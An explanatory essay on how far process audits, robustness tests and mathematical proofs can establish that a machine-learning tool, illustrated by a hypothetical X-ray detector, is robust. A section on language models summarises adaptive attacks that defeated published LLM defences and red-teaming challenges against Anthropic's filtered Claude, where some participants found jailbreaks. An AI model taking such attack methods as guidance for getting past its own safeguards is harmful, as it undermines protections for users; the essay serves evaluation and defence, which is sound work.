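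The Common Criteria illustrates the first of these responses. The National Research Council committee described a typical evaluation, in which the vendor hires a specialist contractor to write the documents and tests the scheme requires. The vendor can often leave troublesome features out of the version under evaluation. A second team then reads the documents, and the product can pass even if that team doesn't understand in any depth how it works.

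Power's argument is a broad interpretation rather than a measurement, and auditors have good reasons to examine controls. If the X-ray company's controls include a well-designed noise test, an auditor who checks it comes close to examining the tool itself. The danger is greatest when a control is mainly paperwork, because a company with a poor tool can produce paperwork as easily as a company with a good one.

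### What changes when the behaviour is learned

Traditional safety standards assume that people write down what software should do and then write code that does it. If the software must sound an alarm when fuel runs low, an auditor can find the code that does this. She can also look for code that she can't trace to any requirement.

This kind of tracing has limits even for ordinary software. In 1993, an Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy winds and slid on a layer of water for nine seconds before its reverse thrust came on. It overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software blocked reverse thrust until the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which the designers had treated as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. According to the National Research Council committee, the software met its specification flawlessly. Because the specification was wrong, a perfect trace from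 requirement to code would only have confirmed that the programmers had implemented a faulty requirement.

With the X-ray tool, the trace ends much earlier. The developers write a program that trains a neural network, and the training sets millions of numbers, called weights, which determine what the tool flags. An auditor can trace the requirement "detect at least 90% of diseased cases" to a collection of images and a training script, but not to any particular weights.

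Measures of code coverage also lose most of their value. Processing a single X-ray runs nearly all the code that computes the network's output, whether the weights are good or useless, so the company's tests could run every line of a tool that detects nothing.

The same process can also produce models that differ in robustness. D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of image models that differed only in the random numbers used in training (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The models in each group scored about equally well on ordinary test images, but their scores diverged on altered images or images from an unfamiliar type of camera. An auditor of the training process would have found nothing to distinguish them. Competent researchers have also published defences that later failed, so following the best methods of the day does not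 guarantee success against attackers.

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), proposes an approach called "learning assurance" to replace the missing trace. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, then shows that the data cover those conditions and suit the task. The developer also plans the training, trains the model and checks its performance and stability. Engineers usually convert the trained model into another form to run on the aircraft's computer, so the developer must also verify the converted version.

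The X-ray company would do the equivalent by listing the scanners and noise levels its tool will encounter and showing that its images represent them. It would then test the trained model, and test it again in the form that hospitals install. Much of this is process evidence, but the approach also requires direct evidence about the model, including its robustness. EASA therefore responds to the loss of tracing partly by adding more process and partly by relying on process less. Learning assurance has no record comparable to DO-178's decades of flights from which anyone could estimate how often systems built this way are robust.

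### How far a pass should move the hospital

An example with invented numbers shows what the missing record would have to contain. Suppose 30% of comparable X-ray tools meet a 90% claim like this one. Teams that pass the process audit built 90% of the tools that meet the claim, and also 60% of the tools that don't, because a team can keep good records of a poor product.

Out of 1,000 such tools, 300 are robust, and 270 of these pass. The other 700 are not robust, and 420 of them pass. Of the 690 tools that pass, 270 are robust, or about 39%. The pass has raised the hospital's confidence that its tool is robust from 30% to 39%, so the tool is still more likely than not to lack robustness.

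With these numbers, the audit would give the hospital a stronger reason to reject a tool that fails than to adopt one that passes. 30 robust tools and 280 others would fail, so the chance that a failed tool is robust is about 10%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If r is the share of tools that are robust, a the pass rate among robust tools and b the pass rate among the rest, then

P(robust, given a pass) = ar / (ar + b(1 − r)).

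A pass multiplies the odds of robustness by the ratio of the two pass rates, a/b, which here is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Different pass rates would change the result a great deal, even if the starting share stayed at 30%.

| Robust tools that pass | Other tools that pass | Chance that a tool that passed is robust |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 30% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 79% |
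| 60% | 90% | 22% |

In the first row the audit is uninformative, because good and bad tools pass equally often. In the last row a pass is evidence against the tool. This could happen if the best tools came from small teams of excellent engineers who wrote little down, while large companies with weak tools had compliance departments. If Power is right that organisations learn to produce what auditors look for, the figures in the second column will tend to rise over time and the audit will become less informative. A pass could bring the hospital to 90% confidence only if no more than about 4% of the tools that fall short passed.

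A second process audit may add very little if another firm reads the same files, because auditors who rely on the same records tend to miss the same things. If the second firm also passes the team, multiplying the odds by 1.5 again, to reach 49%, is valid only if the two firms' errors are independent.

Nobody has measured the two pass rates for AI tools. In principle, researchers could take 200 X-ray tools, audit every team, test every tool on the same noisy images and calculate both rates. Companies would have to give the researchers access to their files and products, and the results would apply only to that audit, that claim and that kind of tool. The results would also depend on the auditors. In the survey that asked about MC/DC, 76% of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between the authorities that approve aircraft software.

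Waiting for failures to show up in use isn't a reliable substitute. The National Research Council committee complained that data on software failures were incomplete and unreliable, and cited a 1986 US government study of more than 1,000 medical device failures, only 1% of which had been reported to the regulator. Without better data, an auditor who writes that a good process makes a tool "likely to be robust" is guessing at both pass rates.

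### What process evidence is good for

Process evidence is still necessary. The National Research Council committee that rejected process as proof of dependability also held that developers' test evidence is not credible without a rigorous process. For instance, developers have to show that the software they tested is the software they shipped.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the tool's true detection rate for diseased cases is 87% at the stated noise level, and the company tests it on 200 diseased X-rays. By luck, it will score 90% or more about 12% of the time. If the company repeats the test on ten fresh sets of 200 and reports only the best score, the chance that this score is at least 90% rises to about 73%. The hospital would see a score from a real test, and only the records of the other nine runs would reveal the problem. Finding those records is a process auditor's job.

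Process evidence also has some bearing on failures that nobody tested for. A noise test gives no information about an image that a technician has flipped left to right. The hospital has more reason for confidence if the team consulted radiologists, looked for unusual ways images go wrong and acted on what it found. This is still an argument from process to product, and it relies on the same unmeasured premise. But even weak evidence is useful where no test exists. For the extremely low failure rates that Littlewood and Strigini considered, the assessor has to get most of her confidence from something other than tests.

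The best argument for auditing the process is that it can provide evidence about versions that don't exist yet. Old test results do not cover an updated tool, and the National Research Council committee warned that even a local change can affect parts that nobody touched. The committee cited a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those cases the developers had introduced the defect while maintaining the software.

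If the X-ray company plans to update its tool every month, a test of version 4.2 will soon be out of date. The hospital has some reason to trust version 4.3 before an outsider tests it if there is evidence that the team reliably repeats the noise test before each release and withholds any version that scores below 90%. How strong that reason is depends on the quality of the test, because if the test uses the wrong kind of noise, the team will repeat the mistake with every release.

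## What robustness tests can establish

A test measures the tool itself, which no audit of the team's records can do. The tester's choice of images determines what the hospital can conclude from a good result. She can add random noise to X-rays, collect X-rays from hospitals the developers never worked with, or search for altered X-rays on which the tool misses a disease.

| How the tester chooses images | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
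|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise of a stated kind | A minimum detection rate on images with that noise | Other changes, and noise that an attacker has designed |
| Collects images from new hospitals | A minimum detection rate at those hospitals | Hospitals unlike them |
| Searches for changes that cause a miss | This search, with this much effort, found few failures | Whether a better search would find more |

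### Random noise

Suppose an independent tester draws 300 X-rays at random from a large archive of confirmed disease cases, adds noise at the stated level and runs version 4.2 on them. The tool flags 285, or 95%. That is above the promised 90%, but another 300 X-rays would probably have given a slightly different score. The hospital therefore wants to know how low the true detection rate could plausibly be.

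Let q be the share of all such cases that the tool misses. The chance of 15 misses or fewer in a sample of 300 is

P(15 or fewer misses) = Σ C(300, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(300 − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, 15,

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 300. This chance shrinks as q grows, and it reaches 5% when q is about 0.076. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the tool detects at least 92.4% of diseased cases at this noise level. The 95% means the same here as it did for the sample of release records.

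The lowest score that would support the 90% claim in this way is 279 out of 300. A score of 275 would not support it, because the lower bound is only 88.5%, even though the score itself is 91.7%.

The bound of 92.4% depends on several assumptions:

- The 300 X-rays are a random draw from the cases the claim covers. The bound would not hold if the archive contained mostly advanced disease, which is easier to spot, or if the company had trained the tool on some of the same images. The images also need to be independent. If they came from 100 patients with three images each, and each patient's images passed or failed together, the evidence would amount to 95 detections out of 100. The lower bound would then be 89.8%, just short of the claim.
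- The simulated noise resembles real noise. A program that adds the same amount of randomness everywhere is a poor imitation of a scanner whose noise is stronger in some parts of the image.
- The system stays the same. The bound describes version 4.2 with the settings the tester used. It also covers only the parts of the system she ran, and Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can arise from interactions between components. A tester who feeds images straight into the neural network could miss a fault in the software that compresses them first.

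Even if all of this holds, the bound is an average, and the tool may do much worse on some kinds of image. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts AI with a conventional program that sorts numbers. A wrong answer from the sorting program means it has a bug, whereas developers judge an AI system by its proportion of correct decisions. The X-ray tool can therefore pass with 15 misses, wherever they fall. Suppose 30 of the 300 images came from portable scanners and accounted for 10 of the misses. The tool would have detected 98% of cases on fixed scanners and 67% on portable ones. The second figure would matter a lot to a hospital that X-rays many patients in bed, so the tester should report results for important groups separately.

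The test also contains no X-rays from healthy patients, so the tester needs a separate set of them, with the same noise, to measure false alarms.

### X-rays from other hospitals

Adding noise to an image changes only one thing, so the result is easy to interpret. Results from a new hospital are harder to interpret because the scanner, the patients, their positioning and the stage of the disease can all change at once.

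To test for this, the tester collects X-rays with confirmed diagnoses from a hospital that contributed nothing to the tool's development and measures the detection rate on the unaltered images. If the tool detects 285 of 300 randomly chosen cases, the lower bound is again 92.4%, this time for that hospital's ordinary images. She doesn't have to guess which changes matter, because the images already contain the ones that occur at that hospital. If the detection rate is low, she will need further tests to find out why.

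The company would probably like to claim that the tool works at hospitals in general. For that claim, the number of hospitals matters more than the number of images. Suppose the tester picks five hospitals at random, examines 300 cases at each, and finds that the tool meets the 90% claim at all five. Let p be the share of all hospitals where it falls short. Using the same reasoning as for the release records,

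(1 − p)^5 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.45.

After 1,500 X-rays, the tester still can't rule out that the tool falls short at up to 45% of hospitals. If she tested 20 hospitals and found no failures, that limit would be about 14%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 hospitals with no failures. These figures assume that she judges every hospital correctly and that the hospitals were chosen at random. In practice, hospitals that volunteer for such a study may have newer scanners and better records than those that don't.

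Settings also change over time, sometimes because of the tool itself. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes feedback loops in which a model's outputs alter its later inputs, as when film recommendations gradually change what viewers like. Something similar could happen in a hospital if radiographers noticed that the tool flagged more cases in one patient position and began to use that position more often. A test done before the hospital adopted the tool could not have included those images.

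### A deliberate search for failures

The 92.4% bound doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the noise, because the calculation assumes that each noise pattern is drawn at random.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) illustrates the difference between random testing and a deliberate attack with a system that fails one time in a billion. Testers who try a million random inputs have just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker needs to find only one. Similarly, if every X-ray had a single damaging noise pattern among a billion harmless ones, a tool that reads X-rays could score 95% on random noise and 0% against an attacker who knew how to find the pattern.

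An adversarial test therefore counts an image as a success only if the tool gets it right under every change the threat model permits. For instance, the rules might allow any change that alters no pixel by more than 3% of the brightness range. The number of possible changes is far too large to try them all, so the tester has to search for damaging ones. Let D be the set of permitted changes and S the changes that her search actually tries. Then

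true robustness = share of images the tool gets right under every change in D

measured robustness = share of images the tool gets right under every change in S.

Since S is only part of D, an image that fails under S also fails under D, but an image that survives S may still fail under some change nobody tried. It follows that

true robustness ≤ measured robustness.

The measured figure is an upper limit on how well the tool performs on the test images, because a different search might find failures that this one missed. The noise test, by contrast, gave the hospital a lower limit.

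Several searches together give a tighter limit on robustness than any one of them. Suppose one search finds failures on 90 of 300 X-rays and another finds them on 80, with 30 X-rays in both groups. Scored separately, the searches suggest that the tool is 70% or 73% robust. But the tool failed on 140 different X-rays, so it is robust on at most 160 of the 300, or 53%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends counting an image against the model if any search makes the model fail on that image.

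Testers have to suit their search to the system, including its defence, which is whatever the developers have added to make the system harder to fool. An adaptive test is one designed with knowledge of that particular defence. Carlini and colleagues think tests that ignore the defence are of very limited use, because existing methods were tuned on older defences and may fail against a new one for uninteresting reasons. They also advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since developers can rarely keep that secret for long.

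Carlini and colleagues argue that worst-case testing is useful even without an attacker, because a system that withstands a capable search for failures is unlikely to fail by chance. But an X-ray tool with poor adversarial robustness may still work well on the noise real scanners produce. A hospital should use its own threat model to decide how much weight to give the worst case.

### Testing published defences again

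The best evidence on how often such searches miss failures comes from researchers who repeated other people's tests. Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Eight proposed defences for image classifiers, and one proposed a way to detect manipulated images. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues' tests defeated six of the methods completely and one partly. These seven had mostly made failures harder for the usual searches to find, without making them much rarer.

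The claims in the other two papers survived. Both used adversarial training, in which developers train a model to classify manipulated images correctly. Accuracy under attack was modest by comparison, at 47% in one paper and about 15% in the other.

The obvious remedy was for every team to run adaptive tests on its own defence, and teams began to do so. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below the published figures. The teams behind twelve confirmed the results, and the other team did not reply.

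| Defence | Accuracy under the original test | Accuracy after re-examination | What the original evaluation had left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser coding of pixel colours, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | A search that worked properly on the new coding |
| Cleaning up the image before classifying it | 46% | 9% | A test of the whole system, which the team dismissed as too difficult and costly |
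| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% | A test across the full range of random choices, which the team called computationally "impossible" |
| Randomly masking and rebuilding the image | 35% | 15% | A proper allowance for the randomness |
| Extra models that detect manipulated images | 30% | 11% | A measure of success that matched the attacker's aim |

The first three rows come from Athalye and colleagues and the last two from Tramèr and colleagues. The tests used different images and limits, so the rows should not be ranked against each other.

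A process auditor would have found little to criticise in most of these teams. Tramèr and colleagues chose only papers that had passed independent review. All thirteen teams published their code or supplied it on request, and nearly all had tried to break their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the team in the last row of the table "seemed to have done everything right", and they at first expected its defence to survive. But the formula that guided the team's search was flawed, and part of the search went towards changes that did not help an attacker. An auditor would have had to understand the formula and know what a better one looked like to find the flaw in the team's records.

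Another team reported results from a well-known standard test, but its own version of the program omitted a step that the usual version includes. An auditor who compared the test's name in the plan and the log would have found a match. Restoring the step and using a search adapted to the defence reduced the accuracy to 0% on one set of images and below 1% on another.

None of the thirteen published figures held up, although nearly every team had made the effort that an auditor would look for. This weakens any argument that a system is robust because it underwent diligent adversarial testing. The result does not estimate how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked papers to illustrate different ideas, but not according to their results. Some of the defences also kept part of their accuracy. All were research prototypes, so the record might look different for commercial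 products.

Part of the explanation may be psychological. Carlini and colleagues observe that people who have spent months building a defence find it easy to believe that it works, particularly once the first few attacks have failed. They then have to switch to trying as hard as they can to prove themselves wrong. An outside tester has no such attachment to the X-ray tool, though she may know less about it.

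An auditor can catch some weak searches without designing a better one. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of trouble:

- The model still gets some images right when the tester allows changes of any size. With no limit, she could replace a diseased X-ray with a healthy one, so a working search should bring the score to zero.
- A much larger permitted change doesn't produce many more failures.
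- Random guessing finds failures that the search missed.
- An attacker with little knowledge of the model does better than one with full knowledge.

A reader could have noticed the last of these in the original results for the defence that recoded pixel colours, without running anything. That defence scored 80% against an attacker with full access but only 67% against images the team had prepared using a different model. An attacker with full access could have used those images too, so the true worst-case figure could not have been above 67%.

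Passing all these checks does not make the measured figure exact. Tramèr and colleagues say that their results remain empirical, and a later search could lower them further. But they give reasons to think their figure for the supposedly faultless defence is close to the truth, including that a much longer search reduced it by only one percentage point. Stronger assurance requires a mathematical proof that covers every permitted change.

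### Scores on image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers responded to the failures partly by standardising the tests. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack, an automated set of four attacks, on every model it lists, so scores are comparable and teams can't choose weak tests.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. Most belong to three groups, one for each of the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all three groups, the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed fraction of the brightness range. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and aircraft. CIFAR-100 has similar photographs in 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000.

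| Benchmark | Largest change to any pixel | Models | Average accuracy on unaltered images | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1% | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.6% | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small, simple photographs. The best model classifies 93.6% of them correctly when they are unaltered and 75.28% when an attacker makes changes that people can barely see. On ImageNet, the best figure under attack is 62.12%. These results follow about a decade of work. The newest CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024, so no new model took the lead in that table in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

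The true figure could be lower, because AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues compared it with their own attacks on four defences and found that it only partly defeated two that they had broken completely. They conclude that no automated tool will ever be enough, because for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The method behind the leading CIFAR-10 model has had some adaptive testing by its own developers. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that an attack designed for the method reduced accuracy further than a standard one, though the method still gave a significant improvement. The developers ran this test on a much smaller model than the leading one, so it doesn't show how far the 75.28% would fall.

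The score could never reach 100% on this benchmark. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found in a small study that people classify about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because the attack alters the rest so much that their original labels no longer fit. If that estimate is right, the best model trails people by about 15 percentage points. The same paper estimates that closing the gap only by training larger models on more data would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

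Robust models also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each robust model with a normally trained one of the same or a similar design, and the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. An X-ray tool hardened against attackers might therefore detect fewer diseased cases on clean images, so the tester should measure its accuracy on clean images as well as its robustness.

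None of these models reads X-rays, and a tool that only has to separate diseased from healthy images has a different task. The figures are still useful for checking sales claims. If the X-ray company said its tool detected 90% of cases against an attacker with full access and similar limits, it would be claiming more than anyone has measured on far simpler pictures. The hospital should ask who searched for attacks, how long they spent, and what they knew about the tool.

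### Language models and red-teaming

Published defences for language models have fared no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve with adaptive tests and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported that attackers almost never succeeded.

Developers of language models also rely on red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can learn how it fails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the AI company Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a version of its Claude model that had extra filters on questions and answers. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for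 a single technique that worked on all ten, and nobody found one.

This result is better evidence than a week in which the developers' own testing found nothing, because many people had a financial reason to succeed. But it concerns techniques that work on every question, so it does not show that nobody obtained a forbidden answer. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for about a week. Anthropic reported that 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge and that four of them passed all eight levels, one of them with a single technique that worked on every level.

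The two versions differed, so the second outcome does not prove that the first version had the same weakness. The hospital's method for 300 X-rays also cannot convert 3,000 hours without a successful attack into a failure rate, because the participants were not a random sample of future attackers. One person with a new idea may also achieve more in an afternoon than a hundred people repeating old ideas for two months.

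## What mathematical proofs of robustness can establish

A mathematical proof can rule out the failures that a search might miss, but only for changes that someone has defined in advance. Suppose F is an image classifier, x is an image and r is a distance. F is locally robust at x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r,

where d measures how far apart two images are. In other words, every image within distance r of x receives the same output as x. The property is "local" because it concerns one image and its neighbours, so a tester with 300 X-rays has to establish it 300 times.

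The choice of d matters a lot. One common choice is the largest change to any pixel, which is used for the 3.1% limit on CIFAR-10. Another is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. A limit on Euclidean distance allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them.

A robustness certificate establishes local robustness for one image, either by proof or with a stated level of statistical confidence. A tool's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Unlike accuracy measured under attack, certified accuracy is a lower limit on worst-case performance, so a better attack cannot reduce the tool's accuracy on those test images below it.

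### Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification, for which an ISO/IEC standard exists, uses a program called a solver. The solver describes the network as a set of equations and inequalities, adds the condition that the output is wrong, and looks for a permitted image that satisfies them all. If no such image exists, the network is robust at x. The problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast on every network.

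Most leading solvers therefore rely on bound propagation. They start with the permitted range of each pixel and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each number inside the network. If the lowest disease score in the final range is still above the tool's cut-off, the solver has proved the property without testing any altered images.

The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose a toy network flags disease whenever its score is above 0. Its only input is a brightness change b between −1 and 1, and its score is

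1.5 − max(0, b) − max(0, −b).

Each of the two "max" terms can be anything from 0 to 1. Subtracting both at their highest gives a lowest score of −0.5, so these bounds don't prove that the network always flags disease. But the two terms can't both be high at once, so the solver can split the problem in half. When b is between 0 and 1, the second term is 0, and when b is between −1 and 0, the first term is 0. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the network flags disease at every permitted brightness. This technique is called branch and bound. The computation it requires grows quickly, because a solver that had to split on 50 terms could face about a quadrillion cases.

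A solver can return three verdicts:

- "Verified" means that no permitted change alters the output.
- "Falsified" means that the solver found a permitted change that does, and can hand over the altered image.
- "Timed out" means that the solver ran out of time, so the answer is unknown.

Suppose the X-ray tool flags 285 of 300 diseased images, and the tester gives those 285 to a solver. The solver verifies 240, falsifies 25 and times out on 20. The worst-case detection rate on the 300 images is then between 80% and 87%. If the company left out the timeouts and the 15 images the tool missed without saying so, it could report 240 out of 265, or 91%. An auditor should therefore check which images the company included in the denominator.

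### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared solvers every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 solvers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Even the winner's results varied widely across six of the benchmarks.

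| Networks | Weights and other parameters | Properties to check | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
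| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the aircraft networks has been a success for the field. Checking their properties originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three solvers settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes for each property.

The 18 properties tested on VGG-16 ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, so the result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. The benchmark's vision transformers are thousands of times smaller, and the winner still left more than a third of their properties unresolved. Transformers, the kind of network that chatbots use, have internal calculations that are harder to bound, and these had already been cut down to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

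α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 properties (94%) in the main part of the competition. I would not infer much from that figure about a commercial product, because almost a third of the properties came from the tiny text classifiers.

Certified accuracy is more useful to a buyer. One of the benchmarks tested image classifiers trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, one of these networks classified 57.2% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5% at the usual limit of 3.1% on the change to any pixel. The leading model on RobustBench classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack at the same limit. These are different models, and a better attack could lower the 75.28% figure, but the gap suggests that requiring proof currently means accepting much lower accuracy.

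With a smaller limit of 0.8%, a wider network reached a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and the solver timed out on another 14.3% of images after 1,000 seconds each. The network's true worst-case accuracy on the test images could therefore be from 60.3% to 74.6%.

### Whether to believe the solver

Solvers are software and contain bugs. Anyone can easily check a "falsified" verdict by running the altered image through the network, but a "verified" verdict comes with no such example to test. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. They penalised the winner once for a wrong result or missing counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 94 times.

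The penalties also miss some errors. A solver called ACT reported all 200 properties of the vision transformers as verified, while the winner verified 123. No other solver produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark team had removed most cases with known counterexamples and warned that the remaining cases might not expose a faulty solver.

Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require solvers to support each "verified" verdict with a proof that a separate program could check. This would be especially helpful for solvers like Vibecheck, the second-place finisher, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck received no penalties, but an auditor would rather check its proofs than its code.

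### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify robustness without examining the network's internals. They build a new classifier, g, from an ordinary classifier, f. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs f on them and returns the most common answer.

Certifying an X-ray x takes five steps:

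1. Choose σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
2. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common answer, say "diseased".
3. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many it calls diseased.
4. From this count, calculate p_A, a lower limit on the probability that f calls a noisy copy diseased. The limit holds with 99.9% confidence. Then set p_B, an upper limit on the probability of any other answer, to 1 − p_A.
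5. If p_A is not above one half, decline to certify x. Otherwise, calculate the radius R.

The formula for the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of values from that distribution fall below 2.33. The theorem guarantees that g gives the same answer for every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than R.

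Suppose σ is 0.5 and f calls 99,100 of the 100,000 copies diseased. Then p_A is just over 0.99 and p_B just under 0.01, so

R ≈ 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

This works because altering x by a distance s moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share of copies that f calls diseased can fall. Cohen and colleagues show that the share falls most when the boundary between f's two answers is flat and at right angles to the direction of the change. The share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, an alteration of size 1 leaves at least 63% of copies on the "diseased" side, and the majority can disappear only when the alteration reaches about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius.

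The theorem holds however f works, so f can be as large as the computer can run. However, f has to recognise disease in very noisy images, so developers normally train it on noisy images.

### How small the certified change is

A 224 × 224 greyscale image has 50,176 pixels. If an attacker spreads an alteration of size 1.16 evenly across them, each pixel changes by 1.16/224, or about 0.0052. That is about 1.3 levels on the usual scale of 255 grey levels, which nobody would notice. The guarantee is valid but covers only a small change. An alteration of the same size concentrated on 100 pixels could change each by about 30 levels.

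The company's 90% claim is about scanner noise, which the certificate does not cover unless the stated noise level is barely visible. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels moves an image of this size by about 4.4, nearly four times the certified radius. The simple test on 300 noisy X-rays is much better evidence for the claim.

Certifying robustness at larger radii lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best of their noise levels for each radius. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% for the classifier used at the smallest of these radii to 44% for the one used at the largest. More noise allows a larger certified radius but also obscures more of the image.

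### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one image. If the tester certifies 240 X-rays from an archive, she has proved nothing about new ones. She can treat the 240 as a sample and estimate how often certification would succeed on similar images, under the same assumptions about random selection as in the noise test. The hospital could also certify each new image as it comes in, if it is willing to pay for the computing.

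A certificate also does not cover changes larger than its radius, even if they look minor. Brightening every pixel by two grey levels moves the example image by about 1.8, which is outside the radius of 1.16. A slight rotation of the patient shifts the edges of the ribs. If that altered 5,000 pixels by 20 levels each, the distance would be about 5.5, even though a radiologist would see the same chest. Nobody has a formula for the full set of images that a new scanner could produce.

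Researchers can prove robustness to other kinds of change if they can describe the change mathematically. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movement, and α,β-CROWN verified 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a generative model to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proof then covers the images that model can produce, which may not match how people write.

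A certificate also shows only that the output stays the same. If a radiologist mislabelled a diseased X-ray as healthy and the tool learned that label, a certificate would prove that the tool makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy would not reveal the error, because the tester scores the tool against the same wrong label. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) addresses the related problem of an attacker changing labels in the training data, which requires a separate guarantee.

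Sometimes an alteration within the certified radius should change the output. In the example, the permitted alterations include brightening a patch of 10 × 10 pixels by almost 30 grey levels. On a chest X-ray reduced to 224 pixels across, such a patch would be very roughly 2 centimetres wide and could pass for a faint nodule. A certificate at this radius for a healthy X-ray would therefore prove that adding the patch does not change the tool's output, so a larger radius is not automatically better for patients.

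Finally, the proof covers only a mathematical description of the model. It usually leaves out other software the hospital installs, such as the software that compresses the image first. The arithmetic can also differ, because many verification methods assume exact numbers while real computers round them, and the results can depend on the order in which a chip performs its additions. Ladner and colleagues had to use the same software version and type of processor throughout to get consistent verdicts on borderline cases.

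### Rerunning the certification

An auditor can reproduce a certificate herself, so she does not have to trust the team as she would with a signed test record. For formal verification, she needs the network file, the images and a precise statement of the property. VNN-COMP uses standard file formats, so she can give the same files to several solvers. Agreement between them is reassuring, though less so if they share code. For example, SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant, uses the same bound-propagation library as the winner.

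Smoothing requires even less access, because the auditor can generate the noise herself, send the noisy copies to f and count the answers. The company can keep its weights secret. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. At that speed, 300 X-rays would take about nine hours. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so she should expect fewer than one false certificate among the 300.

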